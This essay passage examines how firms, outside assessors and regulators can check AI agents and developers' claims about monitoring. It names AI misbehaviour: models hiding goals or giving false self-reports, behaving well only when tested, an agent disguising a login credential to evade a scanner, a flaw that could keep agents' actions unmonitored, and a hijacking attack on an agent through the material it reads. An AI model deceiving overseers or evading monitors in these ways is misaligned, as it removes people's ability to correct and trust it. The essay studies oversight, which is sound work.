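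A lack of warnings doesn't prove that nothing is wrong with the agent, for two other reasons. Whoever altered the model could have suppressed its reports, as Zou and colleagues did by resetting a few components. The model could also detect a problem and not disclose it. Grounding requires only that a report depend on the internal state, so a model that always reported the opposite of its intentions would meet that criterion. Lindsey warns that models with better introspection might become better at hiding goals their developers didn't intend, and suggests that research on model internals may need to produce "lie detectors" for self-reports.

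Before anyone relies on a model's reports of its internal states, someone with access to the model's internals should check at least three things: whether the reports are accurate for states that arise without intervention, whether they change when a researcher changes the state directly, and whether they are more accurate than the predictions of an outsider who reads the same transcript. The checks also have to cover the particular kind of state being reported, because success with one neuron or one kind of question may not carry over to others.

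A firm that rents a model over the internet can't change the model's activations, but it can check some of the agent's self-reports against outcomes. It can compare the agent's stated confidence in its copies with the results of restore tests on a random sample, and see whether another model predicts the results equally well from the transcript. A stated intention is harder to check before the agent acts, so the firm still needs the rule that protects the last verified copy.

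An agent's stated reasons are easier to test. If the agent reports that it deleted a copy because the retention date had passed, the firm can rerun the task several times on a test disk where that copy's retention date is still in the future. If the agent still deletes the copy, the reason it gave was wrong or incomplete.

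## Outside assessors: who checks the developer's account of its agents

A firm that rents an agent can test the agent's stated reasons on a spare disk, but it can't test the developer's monitoring that way. Most of what it knows about the monitoring comes from the developer's self-reports, which are like an agent's statement "remaining copies verified". For example, OpenAI itself supplied the counts of serious flags for Astra and Sol and estimated how early its current monitors would have caught the attack on Hugging Face.

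The likelihood ratio applies to developers' statements too. "Our monitoring is adequate" is weak evidence if a developer with poor monitoring would publish the same sentence. OpenAI's admission that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor is stronger evidence, because it gave customers a reason to hesitate. Developers also recognise that their own statements may not be enough. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards.

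### Interest in the result

A developer that finds a serious fault in its monitoring may have to delay a release, so it has a reason to look less hard for faults or to understate them. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, treats AI agents as a principal-agent problem, in which someone who delegates work knows less about it than whoever does it. Kolt writes about users and their agents, but the public has much the same problem with developers.

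This shows only that a reader can't tell which of the developers' statements to believe, not that the statements are false. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". The state has an interest in a high number and OpenAI in a low one. An assessor with access to the company's incident records could count the incidents.

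Outside assessors can have a stake in their relationship with the developer, even if they are unpaid. OpenAI chose four assessors in November, including Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The AI newsletter thezvi cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and concludes that Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work. Another of the four, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, accepts no payment from OpenAI, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. But Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for a larger assessment with more access, which OpenAI could withhold.

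### Blind spots

Outside checks would be useful even if every developer were honest, because people tend to test for the problems they expect. In 2025, Anthropic had Claude run a small vending machine in its office. The first attempt lost money. The second, with better models and another agent acting as "CEO", did much better. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that when the same system moved to the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, it lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

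The newspaper's staff were simply different people in a different place, so a developer could get some of this benefit by varying its own tests. Finding flaws in a monitoring system takes more skill. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examined OpenAI's internal monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. Another might have let OpenAI's coding agents bypass security restrictions and act with all of their users' permissions.

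OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards on its live systems. The organisations haven't verified the fixes, so this claim is another self-report.

Apollo Research concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider could feasibly learn. But it argues that detecting scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, takes skills that a company doesn't need to build a good product. An outside assessor could develop those skills once and use them at many companies, but only if those companies give it access.

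### A test made once on a finished model

An outsider who only tests the finished model may learn little that the developer didn't. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a model capable of both deceiving people and recognising tests could behave well in a test and differently after release. Such a model would pass the outsider's test as easily as the developer's, so Apollo argues that assessors need deeper access, including to the model's internals. O’Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, recommends standard terms of access for outsiders and stronger safeguards after release.

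Even a sound test goes out of date. Suppose an assessor examines the backup agent in January, and in March the firm connects it to company email. The January result doesn't show whether the agent will send a confidential file to a stranger. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has proposed testing at intervals throughout a system's life. It suggests testing when, for example, a model outperforms all earlier ones, a system gains a new tool such as web search, or outside research finds a way to improve an existing model's performance.

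Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, uses the law of requisite variety to argue more generally that a one-time audit can't be the only form of oversight, because a group of agents that choose their own steps keeps producing new behaviour. Janssen calls this "an application, not an information-theoretic proof".

That caveat matters because the law needs a list of disturbances, responses and outcomes, which Janssen doesn't provide, and because many new behaviours may call for the same response. Suppose the January audit leads the firm to install the rule that protects the last verified copy. The rule would still protect the payroll in March, whatever new reason the agent had found for deleting it. The argument therefore supports the modest conclusion that something has to act while the agent is running, and that an audit can check whether it works.

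Janssen also applies the good regulator theorem only to an overseer that can affect what happens next, so it does not cover an assessor who only writes a report about past events.

### From the September pledges to the November agreements

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

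Six days later, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set five conditions for such evaluations to be credible:

- AI companies don't own or govern the evaluators, have no other significant business with them, and don't make payment depend on the findings.
- Each company admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them publish their disagreements.
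- Evaluators can publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access. Companies can redact only specific kinds of sensitive information, and only within a time limit.
- Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding.
- Evaluators have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, except to customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data.

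On 22 September, OpenAI published its own list of four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the company wants time to fix problems before the findings are published. This is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could use, but customers will meanwhile keep using the system without knowing about the flaw.

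METR published a proposal in October for assessing the worst that a developer's agents might plausibly do. According to the magazine Mother Jones, METR ideally wanted outside researchers to have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the four organisations that would start work:

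| Assessor | What it will examine | A limit on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI chooses which employees it can speak to freely |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | The scope is narrower than METR proposed |
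| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo is sending six people for four months, and will publish two reports. thezvi quotes the four claims it plans to assess:

- Training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
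- Strong tests don't elicit subversion.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The evidence for the third claim depends on the fourth, because the absence of flagged subversion attempts means little unless the monitors would have caught one. The fourth claim may be hard to establish for a model like Astra, which often writes very little reasoning. Checking the first claim requires records of how OpenAI trained its models, since no outsider could check it by questioning the finished model. Apollo will receive a selection of these records.

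### What the assessors are allowed to see

Transluce will have six weeks of access from early December. Staff approved by OpenAI can use a handful of models, read their raw reasoning, and examine selected tests and a large number of transcripts. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce describes the arrangement as "not comparable" to an employee's access.

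These terms meet some of the open letter's conditions. Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control of its report. If it disagrees with OpenAI, it can appeal to an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full findings. But OpenAI can request redactions of any "non-public information", a much broader category than the letter allows.

The ban on publishing results about internal models also leaves an important source of risk out of public reports. The agent that disguised a login credential to get past a scanner was running on a model OpenAI's staff were using at the time. Under Transluce's terms, an assessor who found such behaviour could report it to OpenAI and the committee but not to the public.

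Other critics objected to the limits on conversations with employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

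The Hugging Face incident shows why those conversations matter, because no experiment on a model would reveal why the staff on call let the test continue after a security alert. thezvi objects that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, a question that messages and interviews could help answer.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they matter most for the safety claims being assessed.

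The best argument for restricting access is that assessors could leak secrets to competitors, which CNA reports is a worry among AI companies. The risk is greatest with assessors that work for many developers, the kind Apollo recommends. But this risk is a better reason for confidentiality agreements and secure computers than for limiting the subjects assessors can examine. In the summer pilot, the METR and Redwood researchers used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

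On 1 October, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. According to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, OpenAI accused them of passing on sensitive information, including to an outside review group, without following proper procedures. They replied that they had acted within their remit. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He has since called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to abandon quietly. Whoever is right about the dismissals, employees may now be more cautious about what they tell an assessor.

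### Six days on the Hugging Face incident

That investigation also shows that a short visit limits what an assessor can do. Mother Jones reports that two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit first had two days on site. OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

To read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts of the agents' runs in the six days, three people would each have had to finish about 72 a day, or one about every seven minutes in an eight-hour day. The investigators instead delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged have significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

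The investigators therefore had the same problem as the administrator who reads "remaining copies verified". One set of agents had carried out the attack and another had reported on the transcripts, so people had to decide how much of the second set's work to check. As with the backup agent's reports, checking a random sample would at least let them estimate the error rate.

A short visit can still produce good evidence of a problem, because anyone can verify a flaw once someone has found it. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence that no problem exists. Suppose one transcript in a thousand contains a serious violation, and an assessor carefully reads 300 chosen at random. The chance of seeing none is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74 per cent. The assessor would have to read about 3,000 to bring that chance down to 5 per cent.

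The public may also learn less than the assessors found. After the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and unlike in some earlier evaluations, the assessors couldn't independently disclose the redactions. The assessors expect more transparency in future.

### Voluntary promises and legal duties

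OpenAI links its November agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. President Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

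Self-policing is fast. OpenAI had agreements with four assessors about two months after Altman's pledge, and it could give them access to systems that few people outside the company understand. But the pledge was voluntary, so critics can't force OpenAI to offer more if it gives assessors less than employee-like access.

Illinois's SB 315 makes audits mandatory from 2028, so a developer can't cancel an audit when the results become inconvenient. How much the audit reveals still depends on what the auditor may read and how long they have. In October 2026, three US agencies (the standards body NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA) issued recommended practices, which could give auditors a common set of practices to check against.

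Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight, requires that people be able to understand a high-risk system, intervene in what it does and override it. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, so no firm has to comply with Article 14 yet.

Many agents may never have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a system counts as high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, certain regulated products, or if its intended use is in one of eight listed areas, such as the administration of justice. An agent that clears an ordinary firm's backup disk would probably not meet either condition. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, and a voluntary code of practice describes how to meet them. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that companies'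 influence over codes and standards could weaken the constraints on agents.

They also think the Act's approach to oversight suits agents badly, because people use agents to avoid supervising each step. A more workable reading might be that someone must be able to stop the agent in time and undo what it has done. The firm would need a monitor, a recycling area and a person on call to do this.

### Whether a log can prove that oversight was possible

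If a regulator asked the firm to show that someone could have stopped a particular deletion, the firm would probably produce its logs. Janssen argues that logs often can't answer such questions, even when nobody has tampered with them. A bare log records that an action happened, when it happened and whether the system permitted it. Janssen takes four findings that a court or regulator might need, and the backup disk has a version of each:

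| Finding | What a bare log shows | What the record must add |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the firm? | The agent sent a file | That the file held personal data and the address was outside the firm |
| Could a person have intervened? | The agent deleted a copy at 2:14 | Who had the authority to stop it, and how long they had |
| Did confidential information reach someone barred from it? | One agent read a file and another sent a message | Whether the message drew on the file |
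| Did the agent still have authority? | The agent used its permission to delete | What the permission covered, and whether anyone had revoked it by then |

Janssen concludes that to support such a finding, a record must contain a label that connects the event to a legal category, such as "personal data", and the relation that the finding depends on, such as where information came from or whether a permission was valid at the time. In Janssen's main example, one agent reads confidential files about a business deal, and another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. Both actions are legitimate by themselves. The breach occurs when information passes from the first agent to the second, and a list of separate actions doesn't show that.

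The reasoning is much the same as in Ferrando's condition for monitors, but applied to a log instead of the monitor's input. The criterion is therefore almost true by definition, and Janssen accepts that it would be trivial if firms' records already contained the labels and relations.

A record could meet the criterion and still be inaccurate, because someone could apply the wrong label, leave events out or falsify them. The record also misses information that passes through unmonitored channels, such as when a person reads one screen and types into another. And a complete record of who could have stopped the deletion doesn't show whether they would have noticed it.

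Janssen has designed an experiment to test how much the additions help, but hasn't yet reported results. Three panels of experts would judge the same cases. The first would get a bare log, the second a log that also shows where information came from, and the third a record with both labels and relations. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions about relations, the criterion would be false or trivial for those cases.

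This would mean that collecting more logs isn't enough to satisfy Article 14. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and a bare log may satisfy part of that duty. But the log in the table couldn't show that anyone had been able to intervene before 2:14. Janssen doesn't claim that the Act requires any particular format for records.

### Do public regulators know enough?

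The strongest objection to relying on public regulators is that they may not understand the agents they regulate. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that overseeing agents takes deep technical expertise and expensive institutions, which governments currently struggle to provide. In Europe, responsibility is divided between national authorities and the EU's AI Office, which could also delay action. Kolt adds that conventional monitoring and enforcement might not work for agents that act very fast, in large numbers and for reasons nobody can interpret.

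Some public bodies do have the expertise. In July 2025, specialists at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the specialists at first thought that other protections in the product would prevent attackers from exploiting the flaws. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent through the material it reads. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

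That account comes from OpenAI, and CAISI's access depended on the company's voluntary cooperation. One skilled team can't examine every developer's systems continuously. But a regulator doesn't need all the expertise itself if it can require developers to admit outside assessors. The law would then guarantee the access that OpenAI's four assessors currently have to negotiate. Someone in government would still need to know enough to judge the assessors' reports.
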